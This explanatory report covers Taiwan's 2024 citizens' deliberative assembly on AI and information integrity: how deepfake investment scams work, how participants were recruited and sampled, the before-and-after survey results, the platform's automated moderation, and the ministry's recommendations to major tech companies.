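# Taiwan's 2024 citizens' deliberation on AI, information integrity and online fraud

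## Why Taiwan held the assembly and who ran it

On 23 March 2024, 447 people in Taiwan met online in groups for an afternoon to discuss what large internet platforms should do about AI-generated deception. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, founded in 2022, organised the assembly. Its minister until May 2024 was Audrey Tang, a software developer. The ministry recruited most participants by texting random phone numbers. Four months later, Taiwan's legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act (the Fraud Act), which can make large platforms liable for scam advertisements. Tang has since presented the assembly as the origin of that law.

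The assembly's official title was "Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity". Information integrity means the accuracy, consistency and reliability of the information people come across, here mainly online, and fraud is only one of the things that damage it. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' report on the results, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, gives as examples forged videos of celebrity press conferences, face-swapped photographs and government press releases that no government office had issued. The ministry was also concerned about elections. Taiwan had voted in January, and Tang told foreign visitors in March that the campaign had brought AI-driven attempts to manipulate voters.

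### How the scam works

The fraud that worried the ministry most usually starts with a paid advertisement. The scammer copies the face, and increasingly the voice, of someone people in Taiwan would trust with money, and makes that person appear to recommend an investment. Chung and Chung reported in *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts* that such advertisements had featured Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, and Sophie Chang, wife of the founder of the chipmaker TSMC.

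Scammers pay platforms to show their advertisements. The law firm Winkler Partners, in *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* (2025), describes fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram as a common form of online fraud, because they reach a large audience at once. Lo Shih-hung, a professor of communication, told the Control Yuan that platforms also sell data that lets fraud rings find the people most likely to respond. The Control Yuan is the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates the other branches. Platform review does not always stop these advertisements. A director at Gogolook, an anti-scam company, told the same investigators that rings buy their advertisements through third countries, where the reviewers have never heard of the Taiwanese celebrity in the advertisement and approve anything whose text and format look normal.

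People who respond end up in a private chat, typically an investment group on the messaging app LINE. *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討*, the Control Yuan's 2024 review of the government's measures against telecom and online fraud, describes how the fraud ring then lets the victim make a small profit, argues that investing more will earn more, and steers the victim to a fake trading site or app. When the victim tries to withdraw the balance, the ring demands a security deposit or invents a technical fault. Eventually the account freezes or the site disappears. Fraud rings can use AI in the chat as well as in the advertisement. Tang described chatbots that use fifteen seconds of recorded voice to imitate a celebrity in live one-on-one conversation.

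The money is hard to get back because it goes into a bank account that the ring has bought or tricked out of someone else, moves through further accounts, and often leaves as cryptocurrency. The platform that sold the advertisement is much easier to find than the ring's leaders, because members frequently don't know one another and arresting a low-level member seldom leads to the people in charge.

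The Control Yuan counted 34,947 new telecom and online fraud cases at prosecutors' offices in 2019 and 229,711 in 2023, about 6.6 times as many. (It reports this as growth of 657%, but its own figures give 557%.) These cases rose from a tenth of all investigations prosecutors opened in 2020 to nearly a third in 2023.

Police recorded 13,283 telecom and online fraud cases in 2019 and 20,958 in 2023, a rise of 58%, so the sixfold rise in prosecutors' cases does not mean that scams rose sixfold. People who lend fraud rings their bank accounts probably explain part of the gap. Of the 76,482 people whom prosecutors indicted for this kind of fraud in 2023, 40,956 had only supplied an account or a phone number, so a single scam can generate several prosecutors' cases. The police figure is surely too low, though, because many victims never go to the police.

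In 2023, investment scams made up 31% of all fraud cases police recorded but about 60% of the losses, or NT$5.37 billion (New Taiwan dollars) out of NT$8.88 billion. It is unclear how many involved a deepfake, because police classify fraud by its pretext (an investment, a shopping site, a bogus instalment plan) and not by the technology used.

### The rule Taiwan already had

Taiwan had legislated against deepfake fraud in 2023, the year before the assembly. The government got amendments to five laws passed, some aimed at the scammers themselves. For example, fraud with computer-generated images or voices now carries up to seven years in prison under Article 339-4 of the Criminal Code, as Shan reported in *Legislature passes stiffer jail, fine for deepfake fraud*.

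The amendment that covered platforms was to the Securities Investment Trust and Consulting Act. According to the Control Yuan, the legislature passed it on 30 May 2023. It bars firms outside the licensed investment business from certain kinds of securities advertising and requires platforms to run securities advertisements only under real names. It also makes the platform, whoever placed the advertisement and whoever paid for it jointly and severally liable, which means a victim may claim the whole loss from any one of them. Exceptions can reduce or remove the platform's share.

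Under Article 70-1, as Chung and Chung quote it, a platform "may not publish or broadcast any advertisement that violates" the article's earlier paragraphs, and must take such an advertisement down on its own initiative or by a police deadline. Enforcement rules that the Ministry of the Interior approved on 25 September set that deadline at 24 hours after the platform receives the written notice. The penalty is NT$120,000 for each violation, rising to NT$600,000 after the fifth. The platform must also tell the police who paid for the advertisement.

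Tang described the rule a little differently. A few days before the assembly, Tang met a delegation from the Global Taiwan Institute, a think tank, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs published the transcript as *Conversation with Global Taiwan Institute*. Tang said that Facebook faced no fine, but that if it knowingly carried a deepfake advertisement and somebody lost a million, it owed that million. This matches the amendment on compensation but not the Interior Ministry's rules on fines. Tang may have meant only that liability for compensation was what made Facebook comply, adding that nobody had fined Facebook yet and "they actually complied magically", but giving no figures for that compliance.

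The 2023 rule covered only advertisements for securities investments, so it did not apply to faked celebrities selling anything else. Tang wanted to go further and told the delegation, "We need to do that for each and every harm". Tang said the assembly would find out where people of all parties drew red lines for platforms and "how much state control is warranted for which measures". The ministry would then present the findings to the drafters of an anti-fraud law as evidence of what the public already wanted. Facebook had agreed in 2019 to check the identity of political advertisers, and Tang also planned to extend these checks to all advertisers. The ministry soon gained the authority to press for this, when it took charge of regulating online advertising platforms on 15 April 2024.

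So before the assembly took place, Tang had connected it with fraud legislation. The official documents of the Ministry of Digital Affairs put more emphasis on AI evaluation. In its results report, the ministry said that participants' opinions would help it set fuller and more balanced standards for evaluating AI. The ministry had opened an AI Evaluation Center on 6 December 2023 to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One proposal before the participants was to add information integrity to the centre's criteria, and the ministry later invited AI companies to submit their models. The two purposes are compatible, but they call for different questions, because testing a language model for accuracy does little to stop scammers who buy advertisements.

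### The organisers

The ministry's Administration for Digital Industries held the assembly. The ministry commissioned National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University to do much of the work, and the university's Institute of Science, Technology and Society recruited the participants and analysed their views. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab provided the method and the online platform, which it had developed with another Stanford team. The two universities had already worked together on national deliberations about net-zero carbon emissions in 2021 and responsible AI innovation in 2022.

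The role of the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a large applied research body with government backing, is less clear. The Ministry of Digital Affairs named it as a co-organiser in *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly* and in a later press release, but did not describe a separate task for it in either. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab listed only the ministry, the university and itself in *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*.

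### The 2023 workshops

The assembly also grew out of a project on AI that had little to do with fraud. In May 2023 the Ministry of Digital Affairs joined the Alignment Assemblies of the Collective Intelligence Project, an international non-governmental organisation whose other partners included the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. An alignment assembly is a public deliberation meant to bring AI, or the rules for it, into line with what people want. The ministry wrote in *Alignment Assemblies* that its goal was a public consensus on what Taiwan needs from AI and what risks it sees in the technology.

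The ministry began by collecting opinions online and holding two workshops, in Taipei in August 2023 and in Tainan that September. A centre at National Chengchi University ran the workshops and sorted the online comments into six themes for discussion. The themes included "information identification", the problem of telling what is true from what AI has made up, but not fraud. Information identification emerged from the workshops as one of the main concerns, along with whether workers or employers would gain from the labour that AI saves. In one workshop's summary, preventing harm from false AI information ranks above being able to recognise it. The other summary includes a strong recommendation for compulsory labels on work that people make with AI.

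Most of the workshop participants were volunteers who had already contributed to the Ideathon, an ideas competition within the same project, and the rest were experts invited by the organisers. Designers were heavily over-represented. The Ministry of Digital Affairs acknowledged in *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* that the participants were not a cross-section of Taiwan. It advised the organisers of later events to think more about who takes part, and suggested separate groups for different kinds of participant. The 2024 assembly was consistent with this advice, though the advice may not have been the reason. Its organisers recruited most participants through random text messages and put digital practitioners, people who work in digital or media industries, in their own groups.

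### How a deliberative poll works

The assembly was a deliberative poll. In this format, organisers survey a sample of the public, give the same people balanced briefing material, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The method is meant to measure what people would think after considering an issue, whereas an ordinary opinion poll records the views they already hold, which may be barely formed on a subject like AI regulation. Comparing the first and second surveys shows which opinions changed.

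The university team wrote a handbook that introduced generative AI and set out arguments for and against each proposal. Seven experts advised on the material at a meeting on 6 February. On the day of the assembly, short videos introduced the issues, and Stanford's platform assigned people at random to groups of about ten. The software limited speaking time, encouraged quiet members to talk and transcribed what everyone said. The groups held two rounds of discussion. They chose the two questions they thought most important and put them to a panel of experts. The panel had eight members according to the ministry's results report and ten according to its news item. Participants then took the second survey.

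Participants rate proposals that the organisers have written, which is a weakness for anyone who wants to base a law on the results. Majority support for a proposal is good evidence that participants find it acceptable, but much weaker evidence that they would have come up with it themselves or preferred it to something the handbook left out. The transcripts of the group discussions partly make up for this, because participants could raise whatever they liked there.

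None of the four discussion questions mentions fraud, advertising or compensation for victims, though the proposals under the opening question did include heavy fines for platforms that misuse AI. The Ministry of Digital Affairs worded that question as a choice: "Strengthening self-regulation of large platform operators or strengthening government supervision?" The other three are about how platforms should use AI to protect information integrity, not whether they should. Each begins "How should large platforms use AI to", and they end, in order, "'analyze' emerging threats to information integrity", "help users 'maintain' information integrity" and "'enhance' information integrity standards".

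## What participants thought before and after

### The text message

The Ministry of Digital Affairs began recruitment by sending 200,000 text messages from 111, a short number reserved for government bodies so that people can tell official texts from scams. It sent them to randomly generated mobile numbers, according to *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024), an entry in the public-participation database Participedia. Tang later said that about 170,000 had arrived. The ministry counted 1,760 valid replies, or 0.9% of the texts sent and 1.0% of those delivered.

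Only about 1 in 100 people who received the ministry's text replied, but the ministry was asking strangers to give up a Saturday afternoon. A few weeks later, National Chengchi University invited 25,396 people to the online Taiwan Law and Social Change Survey (2024) and got complete answers from about 4% of them, although all of them had already agreed to take part in online surveys. Still, the people who replied to the ministry were probably more interested in AI than those who didn't, and perhaps more inclined to trust a message from the government.

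The text survives because somebody submitted it to Cofacts, a volunteer fact-checking community, where a contributor called ETT judged it genuine. It announced that the ministry and National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University would hold an online citizens' assembly on "using AI to promote information reliability" (in translation) on the afternoon of 23 March, and invited the recipient to register using a form. It did not mention fraud or deepfakes.

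Tang has since said the texts contained a simple question for the public, "What should we do together about deepfake fraud?" In a 2025 account, Tang said the question was about a "new challenge to information integrity", and in another, about both deepfakes and information integrity. The message contained no question. The linked form may have included one, but people decided whether to open it after reading an invitation about AI and reliable information, so their replies don't show that they wanted to discuss fraud.

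People could also reach the form without receiving a text. ETT told wary readers that they could find a link to the same form on the ministry's website instead. To recruit digital practitioners, the organisers also planned to send the link to digital and news media companies and share it through online social networks. Practitioners sent 573 of the 1,760 valid replies. That is nearly a third, which is a lot for a random draw, so some of them probably found the form in these other ways. If so, the real response rate to the texts was below 1%.

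### Whether the group resembled Taiwan

The university team chose participants by stratified random sampling. It sorted the people who were willing to attend by sex, age and region, then drew at random within each category so that the totals would match the population. On the day, 447 people attended both sessions in 44 groups, 32 for the general public and 12 for practitioners. The survey results come from the 436 who completed both questionnaires.

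The team then weighted the answers by sex, age and region, giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups and less to people from overrepresented ones. It adjusted the weights until the sample no longer differed significantly from the population on any of the three.

Tang has often called the group representative. In one talk Tang described it as "statistically the same as the wider polity", and in another said it matched the population by sex, place of residence, education and occupation. This is roughly right for sex, age and region, although nobody from the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu took part.

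Participants were much more educated than Taiwan's adult population. The ministry reported that 53.6% had a college degree and another 34.7% had a graduate degree, or 88.3% in total. Taiwan is a highly educated country, but a far smaller share of its adults have been to college. Only about 51 of the 436 respondents had stopped at high school or earlier. The team did not weight the results by education, so the published percentages still reflect this imbalance.

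Timmy Lin, a section chief at the ministry, listed occupation among the sampling variables. The team aimed for a group in which 53.6% needed a computer or the internet at work, the national figure for employed people, but 404 of the 436 respondents (92.7%) said they did. The 104 respondents in digital jobs do not account for the difference, since at least 300 of the other 332 (90%) also needed a computer or the internet for work.

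Including practitioners was another departure from random sampling. The plan was to recruit about 50 of them deliberately, for five groups, but they ended up filling 12 groups. In *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, a transcript published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang put their number at 120. The ministry has not published how many of them were recruited through the random texts. It called the participants "450 everyday citizens" in a news item, but in a later press release it listed experts, scholars and digital professionals alongside ordinary citizens.

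(The ministry's report has a smaller slip too. It gives 233 men and 213 women, which makes 446 people, not 436. The percentages beside those numbers fit 223 men, so 233 is probably a typing error.)

The participants were a broad mix of ages and regions, but they were mostly educated people who work with computers and were willing to spend an afternoon talking about AI. They were still much more varied than the volunteers at the 2023 workshops. However, their answers can't be taken as the views of Taiwan's adults without evidence that education and interest in AI make little difference to the results.

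### How the survey measured opinion

Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10, where 0 meant the strongest opposition and 10 the strongest support. The team compared the average scores before and after the discussion with a paired t-test. This test takes each person's second score minus their first, averages those differences, and asks whether the average is too far from zero to be a matter of chance:

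t = d̄ / (s / √n)

Here d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences (how much they vary from person to person) and n is the number of people. With 436 people, a value of t above about 2 or below about −2 is conventionally considered statistically significant. Pairing each person's answers with their own earlier ones makes the test more sensitive, because it removes the variation caused by some people giving higher scores to everything.

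The ministry published neither the t values nor the p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least as large if there were no real change. For the policy proposals it published mainly percentages, counting scores of 0 to 4 as disagreement, 5 as neutral and 6 to 10 as agreement. These percentages are easy to read but leave out how much scores changed within each category. A participant who drops from 10 to 6 still counts as agreeing, but one who drops from 6 to 5 does not. The percentage who agree can therefore fall while the average score stays the same or rises.

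### Support for the proposals

The table gives the percentage of participants who agreed with each proposal before and after the discussion, ordered from the largest rise to the largest fall. The ministry published the "after" figures and the changes. The "before" figures are the "after" figures minus the changes.

| Proposal | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-generated content | about 86 | about 89 | +2.6 |
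| The government should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 87.2 | 86.2 | −1.0 |
| Platforms should require users to label or watermark AI-generated content | 92.2 | 89.7 | −2.5 |
| Platforms' generative AI should draw on diverse sources | 92.8 | 90.1 | −2.7 |
| Platforms' generative AI should rely mainly on internationally accredited information | 86.6 | 83.7 | −2.9 |
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5 | 85.3 | −3.2 |
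| An independent civic group should oversee fact-checking | 83.7 | 79.4 | −4.3 |
| The government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9 | 85.5 | −4.4 |
| Platforms should automatically detect and label posts with AI-generated content | 92.8 | 88.4 | −4.4 |
| Platforms should suspend the accounts of serious offenders until review | 91.8 | 86.9 | −4.9 |
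| Platforms should notify users who have seen misinformation and correct it | 88.8 | 82.1 | −6.7 |
| The government should require the suspension of offending AI systems until review and correction | 90.4 | 83.5 | −6.9 |
| Platforms should offer an easy way to report content and to appeal | 90.3 | 81.9 | −8.4 |
| Platforms should teach users in their feeds to identify sources and AI-generated content | 92.0 | 82.7 | −9.3 |
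| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1 | 55.6 | −27.5 |

After the discussion, 75.0% of participants also agreed that platforms should identify users who often see misinformation and offer them training, and 87.9% wanted the AI Evaluation Center to test language models for information integrity. The average score for the testing proposal rose from 8.14 to 8.19. The ministry did not report the percentage-point change in support for either proposal.

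Support fell for 14 of the 15 proposals in the table. The median change was a fall of 4.4 points, or about 19 people out of 436. Some of the smaller changes, such as the rise for AI detection and the fall for government responsibility, could easily be chance. By a rough calculation, if a tenth of participants crossed the line between 5 and 6 in either direction, chance alone could shift the total by about three points, and if a fifth did, by about four. Chance is a less likely explanation for the falls of seven points or more, or for nearly all the changes going the same way.

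The one large change was in support for algorithm disclosure, which fell by a net 120 people or so. The ministry gave no reason. Participants may have heard an objection they had not considered, for example that publishing algorithms would help bad actors evade detection. The fall is evidence that participants could change their minds in large numbers and did not simply approve whatever the organisers put before them.

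The surplus of practitioners matters for the proposal on algorithm disclosure but much less for the others. Even if all 104 respondents in digital jobs agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility, about 81% of the remaining 332 must have agreed too, ignoring the survey weights. Support for algorithm disclosure among those 332 could have been anywhere from about 42%, if every practitioner supported it, to about 73%, if none did. The ministry did not publish separate survey results for practitioners and the general public, so it is impossible to tell whether most of the public participants still wanted disclosure.

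### Two parties with primary responsibility

The first discussion question asked participants to weigh self-regulation by platforms against government supervision, but in the survey they rated two separate statements about primary responsibility. Of the participants, 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear it and 86.2% agreed that the government should. These figures add up to 171.5%, so at least 71.5% must have agreed with both statements.

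Two parties can't both have the primary responsibility, so most participants probably meant that each should do a great deal, which is a sensible view. The large majorities for fines and for suspending AI systems suggest that participants did not want to leave platforms to regulate themselves. But the survey is little help to an official deciding which of the two should come first when they conflict.

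Later summaries made the result sound more one-sided. The ministry wrote that 85% believed platforms should "enhance self-regulation and take primary responsibility", and Liu shortened this to about 85% support for stronger self-regulation. The statement participants rated, as given in the ministry's detailed results, does not mention self-regulation. None of the proposals in the published results mention fraud, advertisements or compensation for victims, although Tang has since cited support of more than 85% for a package of measures against deepfake advertisements.

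Four days after the assembly, Tang said that participants broadly favoured digital signatures and more oversight of platforms, specifically for advertising and other paid influence, according to the ministry's transcript *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*. The published survey results contain no question about digital signatures, so any evidence that participants favoured them would have to come from the group discussions.

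### Knowledge, trust and views of AI

Participants answered more knowledge questions correctly after the discussion, an average of 3.97 compared with 3.48 before it. The ministry did not say how many questions there were, so it is hard to judge how much participants knew at the start or how large the gain is.

Participants' views of AI changed more than their views on most of the proposals, with more people seeing positive effects and more seeing negative ones. The share who saw a positive impact on their daily life rose by 9.3 points to 76.5%, while the share who saw a negative impact more than doubled, rising by 18.8 points to 34.9%. For work, the positive share rose by 11.5 points to 71.3% and the negative share by 11.9 points to 29.2%. The ministry reported that participants found the subject more complicated than they had expected, which is consistent with the rise in both shares.

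Trust in the ministry rose by 9.2 points to 68.2%. This is weak evidence that the assembly increased trust in the ministry in particular, because trust in scholars and experts rose by 9.8 points and trust in people in the community by 8.2. Participants had just spent an afternoon at an event most of them considered worthwhile, and the ministry behind it had also commissioned the questionnaire. General warmth towards everyone involved could have produced the same increases. The share who thought their own opinion mattered in their community rose more, by 17.3 points to 60.8%. There is no published follow-up survey to show whether any of these effects lasted.

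### Whether discussion produced the agreement

The organisers concluded that attitudes to the proposals became "cautious rather than extreme". The falling percentages and the rise in the number of people who saw harm in AI are consistent with that. A Japanese commentary, *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している* ("Calls for platform responsibility are declining in Taiwan's March 2024 deliberation"), similarly describes the participants' demands as becoming milder.

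The organisers' claim cannot be confirmed because the ministry did not publish how many people moved away from 0 and 10 towards the middle of the scale. Someone who moves from 7 to 3 also lowers the percentage, but has changed sides without becoming less extreme. The ministry published average scores for only one proposal, and that average rose very slightly, which gives no sign of growing caution.

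Every proposal in the table had the support of more than four in five participants before the discussion began, so the discussion did not create the majorities. In April, Tang met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and presented three demands as having "overwhelming support after deliberation": marking AI-generated content and citing its sources, suspending accounts that persistently post deceptive content, and building provenance marking (labels, watermarks or metadata that show how content was made) into AI tools. That fairly describes the closest survey items, which ended with between 87% and 90% support, although support for all of them had been higher before the discussion.

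Such views were not new in Taiwan. Chen (2023), in *【2023假訊息年度大調查】對假訊息「病識感」提高!民眾期待立法但仍缺「社會共識」*, reported on a misinformation survey by the Taiwan FactCheck Education Foundation and National Taiwan University. About 90% of respondents supported a law requiring social media to set up self-regulation against misinformation, and more than 60% thought the government and technology companies should restrict its spread even at some cost to free speech. The questions differ from the assembly's, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but they make it less likely that the assembly's majorities arose only because its participants were unusual. Despite this support, Lo Ping-cheng, a government minister, said at the survey's launch that a proposed law on digital intermediaries had met a backlash in 2022 and that society had yet to agree on how to regulate misinformation without harming free speech.

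It is also uncertain how much of the change was due to the discussion. The usual check is a control group of similar people who answer both surveys but do not attend, and the ministry reported none. The change could therefore partly reflect other things that happened between the surveys, including news about AI, tiredness at the end of a long afternoon and second thoughts from seeing the questions again. These are unlikely to explain the 27.5-point fall for algorithm disclosure, which is too large and too specific, but any of them could plausibly explain a fall of three or four points. Even a control group would not have separated the influence of the handbook from that of the experts or the other people in the group.

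The second survey still has some value to a legislator, because it measured participants' views after the organisers had given them the arguments against each proposal and an afternoon to discuss them. More than 85% still wanted heavy fines for platforms that misuse AI, and nearly 90% still wanted labels on AI-generated content.

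## What the discussion records show about AI's role and the recommendations

### The afternoon

Participants spent only part of the afternoon talking to each other. They also watched two introductory videos of about four and a half minutes each. Their message was that generative AI makes it easy to forge photographs and videos, but that AI can also help people trace a source or check a claim. The groups discussed the first two of the four questions in one session and the last two in another. Participants then had a session with the experts and took the second survey.

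The group discussions were short. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), who developed the platform at Stanford, report in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that two hours of discussion were scheduled and that participants spent a total of 582 hours in the groups. That is an average of at most 78 minutes for each of the 447 people who attended both sessions. The platform normally reserves 15 minutes of a session for choosing questions and about five for instructions. If the organisers kept to that, a group of ten had roughly 35 minutes per session to discuss two of the four questions, or three and a half minutes of speaking time per person.

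### What the automated moderator did

The software used in each group mostly applied fixed rules. Gelauff and colleagues deliberately gave it no moderator persona, so that participants would talk to each other. Lin told British officials in May 2024 that an AI robot had led each group, which makes the software sound more sophisticated than it was.

Everyone's microphone starts muted. A participant who wants to speak clicks a button and either gets the floor at once or joins a queue that the whole group can see. A turn lasts up to 45 seconds, after which the speaker can rejoin the back of the queue. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, usually to report a sound problem or ask for an urgent clarification. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the software prompts the whole group, and it privately prompts anyone who has been silent for about three minutes. Some of these prompts mention an argument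 from the briefing material that the group has hardly discussed. (These are the default settings. The Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the main functions but did not publish the settings it used.)

The agenda stays on screen with the arguments for and against each item. Participants can vote to move on, which requires more than half of the votes cast and at least two people in favour. If no vote passes, the software moves them on once they have used 120% of the time allotted to that item, or 100% for the last one.

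Each participant may propose one question for the experts. The group ranks the proposals, suggests better wording to their authors, and then votes twice to select two. The software combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a question more points the higher each person places it. A question that nearly everyone ranks second can therefore beat one that a few people rank first and the rest rank last.

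AI in the narrower sense was used for three tasks: transcribing speech live, estimating whether each contribution was abusive, and tracking which arguments had come up. When the software flags a contribution as possibly abusive, it polls the other members of the group and sends the result to a human supervisor, who decides whether to silence or remove the speaker. The software does not correct false statements, so the other participants and the experts had to do that.

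Some evidence suggests that groups manage about as well on this platform as with a human moderator. In a Finnish experiment that Gelauff and colleagues cite, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a moderator, by ordinary video call with a moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings. Tang said the platform cost a couple of thousand US dollars, far less than bringing hundreds of people together by high-speed rail.

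### Transcripts, summaries and Talk to the City

On 9 May 2024, Tang told the British officials that participants could interrupt to correct mistakes in the automatic transcript or summary. This is plausible for the transcript, since participants could turn on subtitles and use the 15-second interruption to repeat what they had said. It is doubtful that they could correct a summary, because Gelauff and colleagues list avoiding summaries among their design principles. They adapted these principles from the guidelines for in-person moderators at Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy, which include not expressing opinions. The developers did not add a tool that uses AI to combine the groups' questions into a short list for the experts until April 2025, a year after the assembly.

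Tang also said that the ministry was working with the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research organisation, on a tool called Talk to the City. It is meant to do in a short time what Tang said used to take senior researchers a month, which is to find the main groups of opinion in a large body of discussion. It works roughly like this:

1. The user loads transcripts or written comments, divided into individual contributions.
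2. A large language model rewrites each contribution as one or more short claims, such as "platforms should label AI-generated videos".
3. A second model converts each claim into a long list of numbers, so that claims with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. A clustering algorithm groups the claims whose numbers are close together.
5. The language model reads claims from each group, gives the group a title and writes a summary.
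6. The tool displays the claims as dots on an interactive map, where readers can go back from a claim to the words it came from.

(Later versions have the language model draft a list of topics first and then sort the claims into them.)

This makes thousands of comments much easier to explore, but it can introduce mistakes at several steps. The model may drop a speaker's qualification when it shortens a remark, and the number of groups depends partly on the settings. The size of a group shows how often people made a point, not how many agreed with it, since two talkative people can produce most of the claims in a ten-person discussion.

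There is no public record of anyone running Talk to the City on the March 2024 discussions. Tang said at the same meeting that the ministry had not used it in drafting the anti-fraud bill and that staff had instead read the records from the Stanford platform. Tang still considered the tool experimental and hoped to use it later to help participants revisit the discussion and share it with their communities. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, the institute did use the tool on the earlier project, to produce an interactive report on the opinions collected online in 2023. That may be why some accounts connect the tool with the assembly.

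The ministry's results report does not explain how its summaries of the discussions were produced. It includes no quotations from participants and does not give the number of groups that made each point, so readers cannot tell whether a recommendation came from many groups or only a few.

### How participants rated the discussion

Participants rated the event on a scale from 0 to 10. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, they gave an average of 8.47 for whether the platform gave everyone an opportunity to take part and 8.12 for whether group members participated relatively equally. The event as a whole, the handbook and the session with the experts each scored 8.00.

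The group discussions scored lowest of the three parts of the event, at 7.01. Participants gave 7.04 for whether their group had covered the important aspects of the topic and 7.56 for whether the platform made sure that opposing views were heard. These are still good scores, but they suggest that the software was better at sharing out time than at producing a thorough discussion, which is not surprising given that each person had only about three and a half minutes per session.

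The ratings are evidence that participants found the event fair and worthwhile. They are weak evidence of how the wider public would find it, because people who dislike online meetings or AI were less likely to come. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) described deliberation tasks, such as summarising arguments or detecting disruption, to 1,850 people in Germany. They randomly attributed each task to a human or an AI and asked how interested people would be in taking part. Interest was 0.30 points lower for AI, or about 0.15 standard deviations, and expected quality was also lower. The difference was larger among people who saw AI as risky and largely disappeared among those who saw it as beneficial.

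The effect is small, and the respondents were judging a description rather than an event they had attended. The text message in Taiwan did not mention an automated moderator, but it did announce a discussion about using AI, which could have put off the same sort of people. Speaking times, which the platform records for every participant, would be a better test of equal participation, but the ministry's report does not include them.

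### The recommendations

The ministry drew three recommendations from the discussions, but it has described the first in two ways. In the results report, the first recommendation is about rules and standards for AI. Some participants wanted platforms to regulate themselves in response to public feedback and international norms, while others wanted strict government standards, heavy fines and the suspension of AI systems that damage information integrity. When Tang presented the recommendations to technology companies on 17 April, the first was that the government should keep inviting the public to help make the rules. Tang took this to mean holding at least two assemblies a year.

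The results report also covers public involvement, mostly under evaluation, where participants wanted citizens to have a bigger role so that experts and scholars would not make decisions alone. Tang's point therefore has a basis in the report, but by putting it first, Tang left out the disagreement about who should regulate platforms, the subject of the first discussion question.

The other two recommendations are more consistent. Under one, large platforms should detect AI-generated deception that people can't easily spot, and help users recognise it. In Tang's version, platforms should either show users only trustworthy content or provide a way to verify it, for example with digital signatures. The results report adds that participants wanted better public education and for platforms' own AI to rely mainly on peer-reviewed science and mainstream news. Under the third recommendation, somebody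 outside the platforms should use published criteria to evaluate how well they do this. Participants suggested certifying AI technology and platforms and giving them trust ratings.

The report also records that participants leaned towards giving every user a unique anonymous digital ID. It gives no details of how this would work or how many people supported it. Presumably, a platform could confirm that an account belongs to one real person without learning who that person is, which would make it harder to run thousands of fake accounts. According to a transcript published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang described such a system to Stanford students a few days after the assembly and said that nobody in the assembly thought robots should have anonymous free speech.

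The digital signatures that Tang wanted advertisers to use would reveal who had placed an advertisement, unlike anonymous IDs. The published summary of the discussions therefore gives little support to Tang's claim that participants favoured digital signatures for advertising.

### What worried participants

The ministry also condensed the groups' questions into ten main concerns. Most were about whether the government could regulate AI competently and fairly. Participants asked how it would enforce fines against foreign companies, and whether companies would break the rules anyway if doing so earned more than the fines cost. They asked who would judge whether AI-generated content was true, and how the government could evaluate AI neutrally without suppressing free speech. They also doubted that officials' technology could keep up with the companies'. The remaining concerns included how to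 encourage self-regulation, whether to certify AI products, and whether audit criteria would be public.

More than 85% of participants agreed that the government should bear primary responsibility and impose heavy fines, but their questions suggest that many of them were unsure it could do either well. The questions are good ones, because a fine on a company with no office in Taiwan is hard to collect, and a government that decides what is true can abuse that power.

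Neither the three recommendations nor the ten concerns mention fraud or advertising. Some groups may well have discussed scams, since the handbook and videos covered deepfakes, but the ministry did not report scams as a main theme.

### The meeting with the companies

On 17 April, Tang presented the three demands to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They concerned labels and sources, persistent deceivers, and provenance marking. Tang said the meeting was not a regulator's hearing, though the ministry had taken charge of online advertising platforms that same week. Tang also mentioned that the coming anti-fraud law would include some of these measures.

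The transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs shows that the companies mostly described what they were already doing:

| Company | Labels and sources | Persistent deceivers | Provenance marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Supported labels and was building tools to detect AI content | Reduced the reach of repeat offenders, then removed them | Was working on an industry standard for watermarks |
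| Google | Had required YouTube creators to disclose realistic AI content since March | Planned penalties for creators who kept failing to disclose, but gave no date | Put invisible watermarks in images from its own tools, including those for advertisers |
| OpenAI | Linked to news sources in ChatGPT | Banned chatbots that impersonate real people and enforced this through its usage policies | Added origin data to images from its DALL·E generator |
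| Microsoft | Supported labels "in important scenarios" | Referred to its terms of use | Promised new provenance tools |

Microsoft answered in writing afterwards because its chief technology officer was on a train. Meta's representative, Max Chen, objected to treating AI-generated content as deceptive in itself. He said that Meta removed harmful posts whether or not AI had made them, and that a label did not mean a post was harmful. The objection is reasonable and matters for scams, because a fraudulent advertisement with a genuine photograph can do as much damage as a deepfake. OpenAI's Teddy Lee acknowledged the limits of provenance marking. A screenshot of an image does not keep the origin data, and some platforms delete the data when a user uploads a file.

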